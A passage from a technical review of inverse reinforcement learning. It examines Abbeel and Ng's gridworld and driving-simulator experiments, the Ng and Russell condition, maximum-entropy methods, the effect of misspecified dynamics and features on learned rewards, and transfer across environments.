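Supervised learning normally works between these extremes, with a model flexible enough to fit the expert and smooth enough to generalise. The memoriser would have been closer to this with a very small change, which was to copy the expert's action from the nearest recorded cell whenever it reached an unseen one. This would often be right, because neighbouring cells usually share a destination. Better tools were also available. Abbeel and Ng list Pomerleau's 1989 neural network for driving a vehicle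 among earlier supervised work, but they didn't try a network on the board.

The features also favoured IRL, because the true reward was constant within each of the 64 regions they described. Abbeel and Ng prove that when the features capture the reward only approximately, the loss of performance is at most proportional to the largest error in any state, but their gridworld experiments did not test this bound. On smaller gridworlds, Neu and Szepesvári found that disturbing the features hurt the max-margin version badly.

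The gridworld test scored IRL by the return of the best policy in its collection, while each baseline had only one policy. Identifying the best policy in the collection requires the true reward, which a user of IRL doesn't have. Neu and Szepesvári scored the max-margin version the same way in their own experiments, and they described the practice as "optimistically biasing these measurements".

With plenty of trips, this probably makes little difference. The expert is optimal, so no policy can earn more, and a mixture that earns nearly as much must consist mostly of policies that also earn nearly as much. With two or three trips, the estimate of the expert's feature expectations is rough, so the collection may contain policies for several wrong guesses alongside a good one. Choosing by the true reward then picks out the good one. The bias is therefore probably largest at the left-hand end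 of the chart, where IRL's advantage over the baselines is most impressive. Abbeel and Ng did not report the mixture's return, which would have shown the size of the bias.

### Few trips on a noisy board

In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa question whether a small number of trips is enough. They argue that, in practice, averaging over the recordings gives a good estimate of the expert's feature expectations only if the recordings cover all the states or the dynamics are nearly deterministic. They also show that the learned policy is highly sensitive to errors in these averages.

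A few trips were enough in the gridworld even though it met neither condition, probably because its features are so coarse. A trip of 100 steps includes about 30 random moves of one cell each. Without correction, these would typically shift the endpoint by five or six cells, a third of the width of a region, and the expert corrects for them along the way. Two trips from the same cell will therefore nearly always end in the same region. On an icy road, where one skid can change the rest of the drive, two recordings from the same starting point may have very different feature totals, and the average of a few could be far from the expert's true average.

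Boularias and Chaib-Draa address this problem by using the model for this estimate too. They keep the expert's actions in the recorded states, assume the expert would act optimally everywhere else, and calculate the resulting feature expectations from the known dynamics. They added this step to two later IRL algorithms and tested it on gridworlds and car-racing tasks. It improved the learned policies, and for one of the algorithms they report a particularly large gain when the dynamics were highly random. However, the step makes the algorithms rely more heavily on the model and on the expert being nearly optimal.

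### Five ways to drive on a highway

In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It has five actions: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or drive along the verge on either side. Since it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision.

Abbeel and Ng used 15 features. Five record the car's position across the road, including the two verges. The other ten give the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in car lengths from −7 to +2, with zero meaning a collision. One of them demonstrated each driving style for two minutes in the simulator, which recorded ten samples per second, or 1,200 per style. They then ran the algorithm for 30 iterations on a discretised version of the task and chose a policy by inspection.

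The "nice" style avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style hits as many cars as possible. The "middle lane" style stays in the middle lane and ignores the traffic, so it hits every car in that lane. Of the remaining two styles, one drives in the right lane and swerves off the road to avoid cars, and the other drives on the right verge and swerves back to hit them. The table gives the percentage of time spent in each condition and the weights that produced the selected policy.

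| Style | | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstration | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| | Learned policy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 60.4 | 7.6 |
| | Weight | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | Demonstration | 11.7 | 0 | 6.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 0 |
| | Learned policy | 13.3 | 0 | 10.5 | 32.0 | 57.6 | 0 |
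| | Weight | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane | Demonstration | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Learned policy | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Weight | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The nice policy closely matches the demonstration. The nasty policy matches less closely, spending 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator did. It also hits cars slightly more of the time, so it did better than the demonstrator if collisions were the aim. The guarantee of a close match applies to the mixture of policies, not to a single policy picked by inspection.

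Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory doesn't guarantee it. The signs are mostly what one would expect, but the sizes are harder to believe. Taken literally, the weights for the "nice" style imply that the driver would spend at most 2.2 seconds on the verge instead of in the right lane to avoid one second of collision, which is hard to reconcile with a style that puts safety first. The nine distance features missing from the table may change this trade-off. In the middle-lane style, the right lane has a much worse weight than the left, although the demonstrator never entered either lane and so showed no preference between them.

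### Why the driving results show only mimicry

No true reward existed for any of the five styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not calculate how well the learned policies performed. They judged from videos that the algorithm had reproduced each style qualitatively. They had also designed the features, supplied the demonstrations and chosen the policies themselves. This is enough to show that the method can work on something more lifelike than a gridworld, but not how much better it works than other methods.

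A cloned policy might have done just as well on some of the styles. The middle-lane demonstration shows a single rule, "steer to the middle lane", which almost any supervised learner would learn quickly. The nice style would be a better test, because changing lanes safely depends on the traffic in neighbouring lanes, and two minutes of driving contain only a few such decisions. But the reward depends only on the car's position and the gap in its current lane, and the planner can compute from the dynamics when a lane change would lead to a collision. IRL could plausibly have an advantage here, but Abbeel and Ng did not test for one.

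Syed and Schapire later ran the projection version in a similar simulator and measured how closely it followed two experts. The first drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, with 1.1 per second. The projection policy also drove fast and had the same collision rate. The second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second, and the projection policy matched both figures exactly. Syed and Schapire therefore call the algorithm "an efficient method for mimicking the expert's behavior". Their own algorithm, with the signs of the features fixed in advance, had no collisions or off-road events when it learned from the second expert. They didn't include a cloned policy either, and a perfect clone would have matched each expert just as closely as the projection policy.

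### When the gridworld result should carry over

In the gridworld, IRL needs fewer demonstrations than a memoriser but does not end with a better policy, because a memoriser with enough recordings of an optimal expert also becomes optimal. The result therefore matters mainly for tasks where an expert can demonstrate only a small fraction of the situations the learner will face. Where recordings are plentiful, as they are for ordinary driving, IRL needs some other justification.

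It also requires an accurate model of the dynamics from the start. If the learner had to estimate the dynamics from the same ten trips, it would know little about what its actions do in the 94 percent of cells that the expert never visited, and it could not plan reliable routes through them. Someone must also be able to name a modest number of features that determine the reward. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward, but a few trips would reveal almost nothing about most of the weights.

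The best action must also vary in ways that a supervised learner can't easily pick up from the recordings. On the board, the expert's choice depends on the distances to several destinations, which the baselines could not work out. The 2004 experiments don't show how often a better classifier would have done so.

Abbeel and Ng also did not test whether a learned reward transfers to new conditions. The learner always acted on the same board as the expert, with the same rate of failed moves. A simple test would have been to put a wall across the board after recording the expert. The memoriser would have kept walking into the wall, while the IRL learner, with an updated model, could have planned a way round it.

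## Why the dynamics must be known, and what happens when they are wrong

An IRL learner can plan a way round a new wall only if its model includes the wall. It also needs a model earlier, to infer the expert's preferences, because what a choice shows about those preferences depends on where the other actions would have led.

Suppose a walker can get home by a five-step path along a cliff or a seven-step path inland. Each step loses one point, there is no discounting, and the cliff path has a 10 percent chance of a fall, which loses a further C points. The walker goes inland. If that was the better choice, 5 + 0.1·C is at least 7, so a fall is at least as bad as 20 steps. A learner whose model puts the risk at 1 percent would infer from the same walk that a fall is at least as bad as 200 steps. If the model leaves out falls, no value of C explains the detour, and the learner has to add a penalty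 of at least 0.4 points to each of the cliff path's five steps.

These errors do no harm while the learner faces the same choice with the same wrong model. With a risk of 1 percent and C = 250, the cliff path has an expected return of −7.5 and the learner goes inland, as the walker did. The errors become harmful when someone corrects the model but keeps the learned reward. At the true risk of 10 percent, a penalty of 250 makes the learner accept a detour of 25 steps, whereas a walker whose real C is 25 would accept only two. The learner that assigned the penalty to the path itself will keep avoiding that path after someone puts up a railing, and will walk along any other cliff.

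The model has to contain the dynamics that the expert believes in. If the real risk is 1 percent but the walker believes it is 10 percent, a learner that knows the true risk still infers a penalty of at least 200. Economists usually rule out such mistakes by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and they also give an example of inferring beliefs from a known reward. A tennis player's reward for a game is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) could use professionals' choices of where to serve to infer what the players believed about their chances.

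### The Ng and Russell condition

The first result in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is a1. The policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

R is a list of rewards, one per state. P_a1 is a table with one row per state, which gives the probability of each next state after the expert's action, and P_a is the same table for the alternative. The inverse looks forbidding but is just a way of adding up the future:

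(I − γP_a1)^(-1) = I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …

The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits the expert makes to s′ after starting in s. Multiplying by R weights these visits by their rewards and gives the expert's expected return from each state, usually written V. The first bracket compares the average V of the next state after the expert's action with the average after the alternative. So the condition means that the expert could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its usual policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition from the ordinary definition of an optimal action. The current state's reward cancels in the derivation because the expert collects it whichever action it takes.

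Each state and alternative action gives one inequality, for a total of 49,152 on the 2004 gridworld. If the transition probabilities are known, every inequality is linear in R, and a standard linear program can select one of the rewards that satisfy them all. If they are unknown, the problem is no longer linear, because the unknown probabilities multiply the unknown rewards and each other.

P_a is the difficult term because it describes actions the expert did not take. The walker's inequality at the fork compares the value of the inland path with 0.9 times the value of a safe cliff walk plus 0.1 times the value of a fall. The 0.1 comes from P_a and can't be estimated from recordings of inland walks, however many there are.

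### Two passes through the model

Experts rarely act optimally at every step, so maximum-entropy IRL treats worse paths as less probable but still possible. In Ziebart and colleagues' version for deterministic dynamics, a path's probability is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals, θ lists their weights, and θ·f is the path's total reward. Two paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, this one assumes the least beyond those averages.

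The gradient for fitting the weights is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the learner raises the weight of any feature whose average total is higher for the expert. Computing the model's totals is harder, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes over the states to avoid listing every path.

The backward pass starts with Z = 1 in every state and repeatedly computes

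Z(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · e^r(s) · Z(s′), and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a)

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Z(s) adds up the weight of all the paths that lead on from s, and Z(s, a)/Z(s) is the probability of choosing a there. The forward pass starts from the initial state and spreads probability through the model one step at a time:

D(s′, t+1) = Σ D(s, t) · P(a|s) · P(s′|s, a)

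Summing D over time gives the expected number of visits to each state, which determines the model's feature totals. Both passes use the transition probabilities, and the learner repeats both after every change to the weights.

Ziebart and colleagues predicted drivers' routes, a task whose dynamics take almost no work to specify because, on a road map, a left turn always leads to the street on the left. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments and used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers to learn weights for 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for a simple fastest-route model and 75.3 percent for a competing max-margin method.

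When actions have random results, the two passes are only an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues justify by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The cliff example shows what can happen when the effect is large. The backward pass gives the inland path a weight of e⁻⁷ and the cliff path a weight of e⁻⁵·(0.9 + 0.1·e⁻ᶜ). However large C becomes, the cliff path's weight never falls below 0.9·e⁻⁵, so the model predicts that path at least 87 percent of the time. When C is large, nearly all of this weight comes from the 90 percent of walks that end safely, as if the walker could choose the outcome.

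A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages over the possible outcomes of an action before taking the exponential. The cliff path then scores −5 − 0.1·C, and a penalty of 50 lowers its probability to 5 percent. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The causal version handles chance correctly, but it needs the transition probabilities just as much as the original does.

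### When the expert's bad luck looks deliberate

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) directly analyzes the effect of wrong dynamics. Its learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL to match how often the expert visits each state, but the expert's environment behaves differently from the learner's.

Their smallest example has a start state, a good state worth 1 point per step and a bad state worth −1. Neither the good state nor the bad state can be left. The expert always takes the action meant to reach the good state, but in its environment this action leads to the bad state with probability ε. In the learner's environment the action never fails, so to match how often the expert visits each state, the learner must deliberately choose the bad state with probability ε. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the learner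 earns a discounted total of 79.2 points, whereas always choosing the good state would earn 99.

Any method that matches feature expectations, including Abbeel and Ng's, can make this mistake. The Ng and Russell condition, which compares actions instead of visits, avoids it in this example. For any ε below 1, it implies only that the good state is worth at least as much as the bad one, which is correct.

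If we swap the two environments, the expert always reaches the good state and the learner cannot, so no learner policy can match the expert and the optimisation problem has no solution. Viano and colleagues give a matrix rank test that detects such cases.

They also bound the loss in return by

γ · R_max / (1−γ)² · d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d measures the disagreement between the two sets of dynamics. To get d, take the state and action where they disagree most and add up the absolute differences in the next-state probabilities. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 9,900·d. Moving just over one percentage point of probability from one next state to another, in a single state, is enough to push it past 200, the largest loss possible. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but the loss in their example is only γ/(1−γ)·d, a hundred times smaller.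 The example confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, though not that it can grow with the square of the horizon.

Viano and colleagues ran experiments on four gridworlds and a fifth grid with a nonlinear reward. The dynamics sent the agent to a random cell up to 20 percent of the time for the expert and up to 10 percent for the learner. The standard method got worse as the expert's noise rose. Their remedy adds an opponent that takes control with a small fixed probability and makes the worst available move. In the three-state example, an opponent that intervenes with probability ε causes exactly the failures that the expert suffered, so the learner can match the expert's state visits while always choosing well itself. On the grids, this kept performance close to that of a learner that knew the true reward, but it slightly reduced performance when the expert's noise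 was low. The user also has to set the opponent's strength. If the opponent is too weak, performance drops again, so in practice the user needs at least a rough idea of how wrong the model is.

### How wrong can the reward be?

A policy can still work well when errors in the assumed dynamics have made the inferred reward badly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how close an inferred reward is guaranteed to be to the true one. They measure the distance between the two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way, and they describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly unrelated. They prove that if the assumed dynamics differ even slightly from the true ones, the usual models of expert behaviour cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification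 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached a similar conclusion with a cruder test that could not distinguish small errors from large ones.

The cliff example helps explain this result. Suppose the reward depends on how an action turns out, and the learner assumes a 1 percent risk of falling. Adding a bonus of x points for a safe walk and a further penalty of 99x for a fall changes the average reward by 0.99x − 0.99x = 0, so the new reward explains the walker's behaviour as well as the old one, whatever x is. But if the true risk is 1.1 percent, the addition lowers the average reward by 0.1x. With x = 1,000, the cliff path looks 100 points worse than it is. Reducing the error in the assumed risk doesn't help, because a larger x can produce the same distortion.

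The theorem is strong mainly because it allows every conceivable reward. When only C was unknown, the same change in the risk moved the lower bound from 200 to 182, an error in proportion to the mistake. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among those allowed. A walker who simply dislikes heights would not meet this condition, because no value of C can describe that reward.

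A restriction is not always enough, either. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that, with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in a reward's parameters. The errors may be smaller in practice than in the worst case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found large errors when a learner misjudged how people make decisions, but also found that the errors shrank as the assumptions improved.

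A more reassuring-looking theorem appears in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which extends a single-agent result to several agents. For every reward that fits the true problem, some reward that fits the estimated problem differs from it by at most

γ · Σ |V(s′) · (P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a))|

at each state and action, where P̂ is the estimated model. A second term covers actions that the learner wrongly thinks the expert takes. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem, since it promises only that a good answer is among the candidates, and the learner has no way to tell which one it is. The multiplication by V also makes the promise weak over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, moving one percentage point of probability from a state worth 100 to one worth nothing allows an error of 0.99, nearly the whole range of the reward.

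### Learning the model as well

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can estimate them from recordings of the expert. Abbeel and Ng proposed such a method in 2005. As The Gradient describes it, the learner estimates the transition probabilities from the expert's trials, computes the best policy for the estimated model and tries it in the real environment. If the policy performs worse than the expert, the learner adds the new trajectories to its data and repeats the process. It never explores at random, which matters for systems such as helicopters, because flying one at random would crash it.

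In the walker example, suppose the learner first estimates that the cliff path is safe when it is not. It takes the path, eventually falls, and corrects the estimate. If it instead greatly overestimates the danger, it never takes the path and never discovers the error. This doesn't hurt performance, because the expert also went inland. But the method measures the reward collected in each trial, so it assumes that the reward is already known. A learner that also had to infer the reward would keep its wrong estimate of the risk and infer the wrong penalty from it.

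*Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) says that most earlier work with explicit models assumed the model was known, and names helicopter flight as an exception. Das and colleagues' system learned a model for a robot arm. A network tracked a few points in the camera image and predicted how they would move when the joints moved. The training data came from waving the joints back and forth for simple tasks and from expert demonstrations for complex ones. The robot could then infer a cost function from videos of people and reproduce two basic manipulation tasks. Waving an arm is an easy way to see what actions do, but few other machines allow it. Das and colleagues also assumed that the learned model was good enough for the task.

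More demonstrations don't remove the error that a wrong dynamics model causes in the learned reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows this for a related problem, in which people compare pairs of trajectories and the learner cannot observe the state directly. Errors in the learned model distort the learner's estimates of the hidden state, which distorts the features and therefore the learned reward. One part of the paper's error bound vanishes as people make more comparisons, but the part caused by the model remains until the model improves.

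Herman and colleagues (2016) estimate rewards and dynamics together, choosing the combination that makes the recorded actions and transitions most probable, much as Rust's econometric method can. This is useful because the expert's choices carry information about transitions the expert avoided. For example, a detour around a cliff is evidence that the cliff is dangerous, even if nobody in the recordings goes near it.

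But the detour shows only that risk times penalty is at least 2. A 10 percent risk with a penalty of 20 and a 1 percent risk with a penalty of 200 explain it equally well. More generally, for a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, Rawat and Rust count 431 unknowns in the rewards, dynamics and discount factor, while an expert's policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. Recorded transitions fill in some of the dynamics, but the rest has to come from assumptions that link one place to another, such as wet rock being equally slippery everywhere. Joint estimation is worth the extra effort when someone can defend such an assumption.

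### Replacing the model with samples

Other methods avoid estimating the transition probabilities by using a ratio in which they cancel. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. If two policies act in the same environment, the environment's probabilities for a given trajectory are the same under both, so they cancel when the trajectory's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other.

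Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters published in 2011, uses this to do without the forward pass. The learner collects trajectories with any convenient policy and gives each one a weight proportional to

e^(θ·f) × (reference policy's action probabilities) / (sampling policy's action probabilities)

The reference policy describes how the agent would behave without any reward. The learner then uses the weighted average of the feature totals f in place of the model's totals, and adjusts θ by comparing this average with the expert's totals. None of these calculations uses transition probabilities.

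The samples have to contain the information the model would have supplied. If each walk along the cliff carries a 10 percent risk of a fall, there is a 12 percent chance that twenty walks include no falls. At a 1 percent risk, that chance is 82 percent. Small differences between the two policies also compound over long trajectories. If their action probabilities differ by 10 percent at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000, and a handful of trajectories can dominate the average. The exponential also gives extra weight to lucky outcomes here, as it does in Ziebart and colleagues' approximation.

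Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reduces the second problem by updating the sampling policy along with the reward, which is a neural network. After each change to the reward, the learner improves the policy slightly under the new reward and collects new trajectories, so the samples concentrate on behaviour that scores well under the current reward. With this method, a real robot arm learned to place dishes in a rack and to pour. The arm had to keep running throughout learning, and Das and colleagues note that the method relied on people physically guiding the arm through the demonstrations.

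Rawat and Rust use "model-free" to mean only that a method does without explicit knowledge of the transition probabilities. Something still has to produce the next state when the learner tries an action, usually a simulator if not the real world. They observe that most recent successes of reinforcement learning rely on a model to simulate outcomes even when the learning algorithm is model-free. A good simulator therefore amounts to knowing the dynamics for the purposes of this section, even if the transition probabilities aren't written out in a table. A model-free method that needs fresh samples doesn't help someone who has neither a simulator nor permission to experiment.

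Offline IRL is meant for that last situation. It starts from the demonstrations and a larger fixed dataset of other behaviour, which need not be good but should be varied. Zeng and colleagues (2023) train a model on such data and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, so that the learner doesn't exploit the model's errors where data is missing. But the penalty can also make the expert's reward harder to infer. If the dataset contains few cliff walks, the penalty alone may explain why the expert goes inland, and the demonstrations then provide no information about how bad a fall is. Accurate inference therefore depends on whether the dataset includes the alternatives the expert rejected.

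### One environment is not enough for transfer

Even perfect knowledge of the dynamics leaves the reward ambiguous, as the shaping example with the middle lane showed. Cao and colleagues (2021) described exactly how ambiguous, for an expert of the maximum-entropy kind. If the expert chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), every reward that explains its behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

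and any choice of the numbers V(s) will do. Setting them all to zero gives the logarithm of the cloned policy, the useless reward that Rawat and Rust warn about. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 rewards to find, and one environment leaves 20 numbers free.

If the same expert also acts under different dynamics, the same reward must satisfy a second equation of this form, with a new policy, new transition probabilities and new numbers V₂(s). Setting the two expressions equal gives 100 equations in 40 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward. Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a test for whether they differ enough, which is that a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities must have rank 39, one less than the number of unknowns. The test requires both sets of dynamics, so resolving the ambiguity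 this way makes knowledge of the environment more important.

The cliff example shows the same thing more simply. At a 10 percent risk, the walker's detour implied a penalty of at least 20. If the walker takes the cliff path on a dry day, when the risk is 5 percent, the penalty is at most 40. We would have learned nothing more from watching another detour at 10 percent. If a railing removes the risk and the walker still goes inland, the walker must dislike the path itself.

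Adversarial IRL, or AIRL (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018), tries to get a transferable reward from one environment by building a restriction into its form. The method trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its moves indistinguishable. Inside the classifier is a function

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

in which h can absorb any shaping, and afterwards the user keeps only g. Because g depends on the state alone, it can't store a bonus for an action that worked only under the old dynamics. In tests, g was good enough to train new policies after a wall in a maze had moved and after a simulated four-legged robot had lost the use of two legs, while rewards that also depended on actions failed. The supporting theory requires that the true reward depend only on the state and that the dynamics be deterministic, so it does not cover the cliff.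 And as Viano and colleagues point out, AIRL has access to the expert's environment throughout training. The dynamics change only afterwards.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

If several environments are available and demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. At a 7 percent risk, the walker's choice would show whether the penalty is above or below about 29, which nearly halves the range from 20 to 40. Villin and colleagues developed an algorithm with guarantees based on this idea. Their learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. It then always picks the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

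They prove that after this first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, a further error can remain even with unlimited demonstrations, because some parts of the reward may affect behaviour there but not in any environment in the set.

In one set of experiments, Villin and colleagues used random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss in return, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments, while the "mixed" sets also contained near-duplicates and outliers.

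| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method (Buening and colleagues, 2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

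Active choice helped most in the mixed sets, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. It also worked better without the first phase that the proofs require, so that requirement is evidently stricter than necessary.

In the last two rows, IRL with demonstrations from one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. The conditions were hard for IRL, since every state and action had its own feature and nothing restricted the reward. But this result matters more than the first row, because the hope of better transfer is the main reason to learn a reward at all.

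Villin and colleagues also tried 100 random mazes, each with 49 states and three goals of different value. When the algorithm chose the mazes from the start, 20 demonstrations were as useful as 100 from mazes taken in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary cells.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the dynamics of every environment exactly, as well as how consistently the expert picks the better action. An appendix covers experts who depart from the assumed behaviour, which adds an error proportional to the departure. The algorithm also has to compute a separate optimal policy for each environment it has used whenever the reward estimate changes. Villin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

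## Rewards as weighted sums of known features

Villin and colleagues gave every state and action its own feature in the single-environment test where IRL transferred worse than cloning, so watching the expert in one state revealed nothing about the reward in another. Most IRL methods instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a short list of known features. This reduces the data needed and makes the weights easy to find, but someone has to choose the features, and the reward may depend on something they left out.

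### What a weighted sum makes easier

When the reward depends on a short list of features, what the learner finds out in one state applies to other states with the same features. This is why Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

The search for the weights is also well behaved. For any policy π, the return w·μ(π) is a linear function of the weights. The best achievable return is the largest of these linear functions, and the maximum of linear functions is always convex, or bowl-shaped. Subtracting the expert's return, which is also linear in w, leaves a convex gap:

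max over π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a descent method can't get stuck at weights that are only better than nearby ones. Weights of zero also close the gap, so a method needs something more, such as a margin or an entropy term. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the maximum-entropy loss is also convex whenever the reward is linear in the weights.

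With a neural network reward, the loss is no longer convex in the weights. A minimal example is the reward a·b·φ, with two weights a and b. The reward is φ when a and b are both 1 or both −1, but halfway between those settings both weights are 0 and the reward is 0 everywhere. If φ fits the demonstrations best, the loss has two equally good minima with a worse point between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

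The same geometry is useful when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them. If someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights w must satisfy w·(f_A − f_B) > 0, where f lists a trajectory's feature totals. This rules out half of all possible weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits weights by asking for such comparisons until only a small convex region of weights is left. It defends linear rewards partly because these tools make sense only in a linear setting and partly because people can interpret the weights. For preferences that aren't linear, it cites Ng and Russell's advice to put the nonlinearity into the features.

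### A feature for every state and action

Abbeel and Ng call the linear assumption "fairly unrestrictive" if the set of features is rich enough, since one feature per state-action pair would allow any reward. But with that many features, the assumption no longer reduces the amount of data needed.

With the 65,536 features that the gridworld would need, the tighter version of the bound on demonstrations rises from 157,000 trajectories to about 310 billion. The larger number of features alone raises it only to 296,000. The rest of the increase comes from the bound's assumption that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Each region has 256 cells and four actions, so one region weight becomes 1,024 equal weights, and the sum rises from 1 to 1,024. To satisfy the assumption, we have to divide every weight by 1,024, which turns an error of 1 in the return into an error of 1/1,024.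 Because the bound grows with the inverse square of the error, this multiplies it by 1,024², or about a million.

A list of features long enough to represent any reward as a weighted sum is too long to learn from. In practice, the designer has to choose a shorter list that can still describe what the expert wants.

### The cost of a missing feature

Suppose the list falls short. The true reward is then w·φ(s) + d(s), where d(s) is the part that no weighted sum of the features captures, and let e be the largest absolute value of d in any state. For any policy,

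true return of π = w·μ(π) + E[Σ γᵗ d(sₜ)]

The last term lies between −e/(1−γ) and e/(1−γ), because it adds up discounted errors of at most e. If the learner has matched the expert's feature expectations to within ε, the features account for a loss of at most ε. In the worst case the expert also gains e at every step from the missing part while the learner loses e, which gives

loss ≤ ε + 2e/(1−γ)

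Abbeel and Ng call this "graceful degradation", but e is multiplied by 2/(1−γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.99. An error of 0.05 per step can therefore reduce the return by 10 points, out of a maximum of 100.

In a worst-case example, the left lane is worth 0.55 per step and the right lane 0.45, but no feature distinguishes them. The expert stays in the left lane and earns 55, while a learner that stays in the right lane earns 45 with the same feature expectations. Because the distance between their feature expectations is zero, the algorithm stops without detecting the difference in reward.

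Ordinary preferences can produce errors much larger than 0.05. Suppose a driver doesn't mind speed or a short gap separately but loses 1 point per step for both together. The features are "fast" and "close", each either 0 or 1. Whatever weights and constant the learner uses, the fitted reward is wrong by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four combinations, and the bound becomes 50 points out of 100. Adding a third feature, "fast and close", reduces the error to zero. Ng and Russell had this remedy in mind, and it works if the designer already knows which combination matters.

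The bound is often pessimistic because only the difference between what the expert and the learner collect from d matters. If the errors vary haphazardly from cell to cell, both probably collect about the same amount. The difference is large in the lane example because the error always favours the same lane, and the expert knows which one.

### An experiment with distorted features

Neu and Szepesvári tested the effect of imperfect features. They used 10 × 10 grids on which 70 percent of moves succeed, and built the reward from five essentially random features with weights between −1 and 1. The training data were ten 100-step trajectories from an optimal expert.

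They compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with their own method, which also learns reward weights but judges them by the expert's actions. It computes the best policy for the current weights, softens it so that better actions are more probable rather than certain, and measures how far the action probabilities are from the expert's. It then changes the weights to reduce this error. With plain gradients, the step size depends on how the designer expressed the features. Natural gradients measure a step by how much it changes the policy, so in theory the method takes the same path whatever units the features have. A third variant, RPROP, adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

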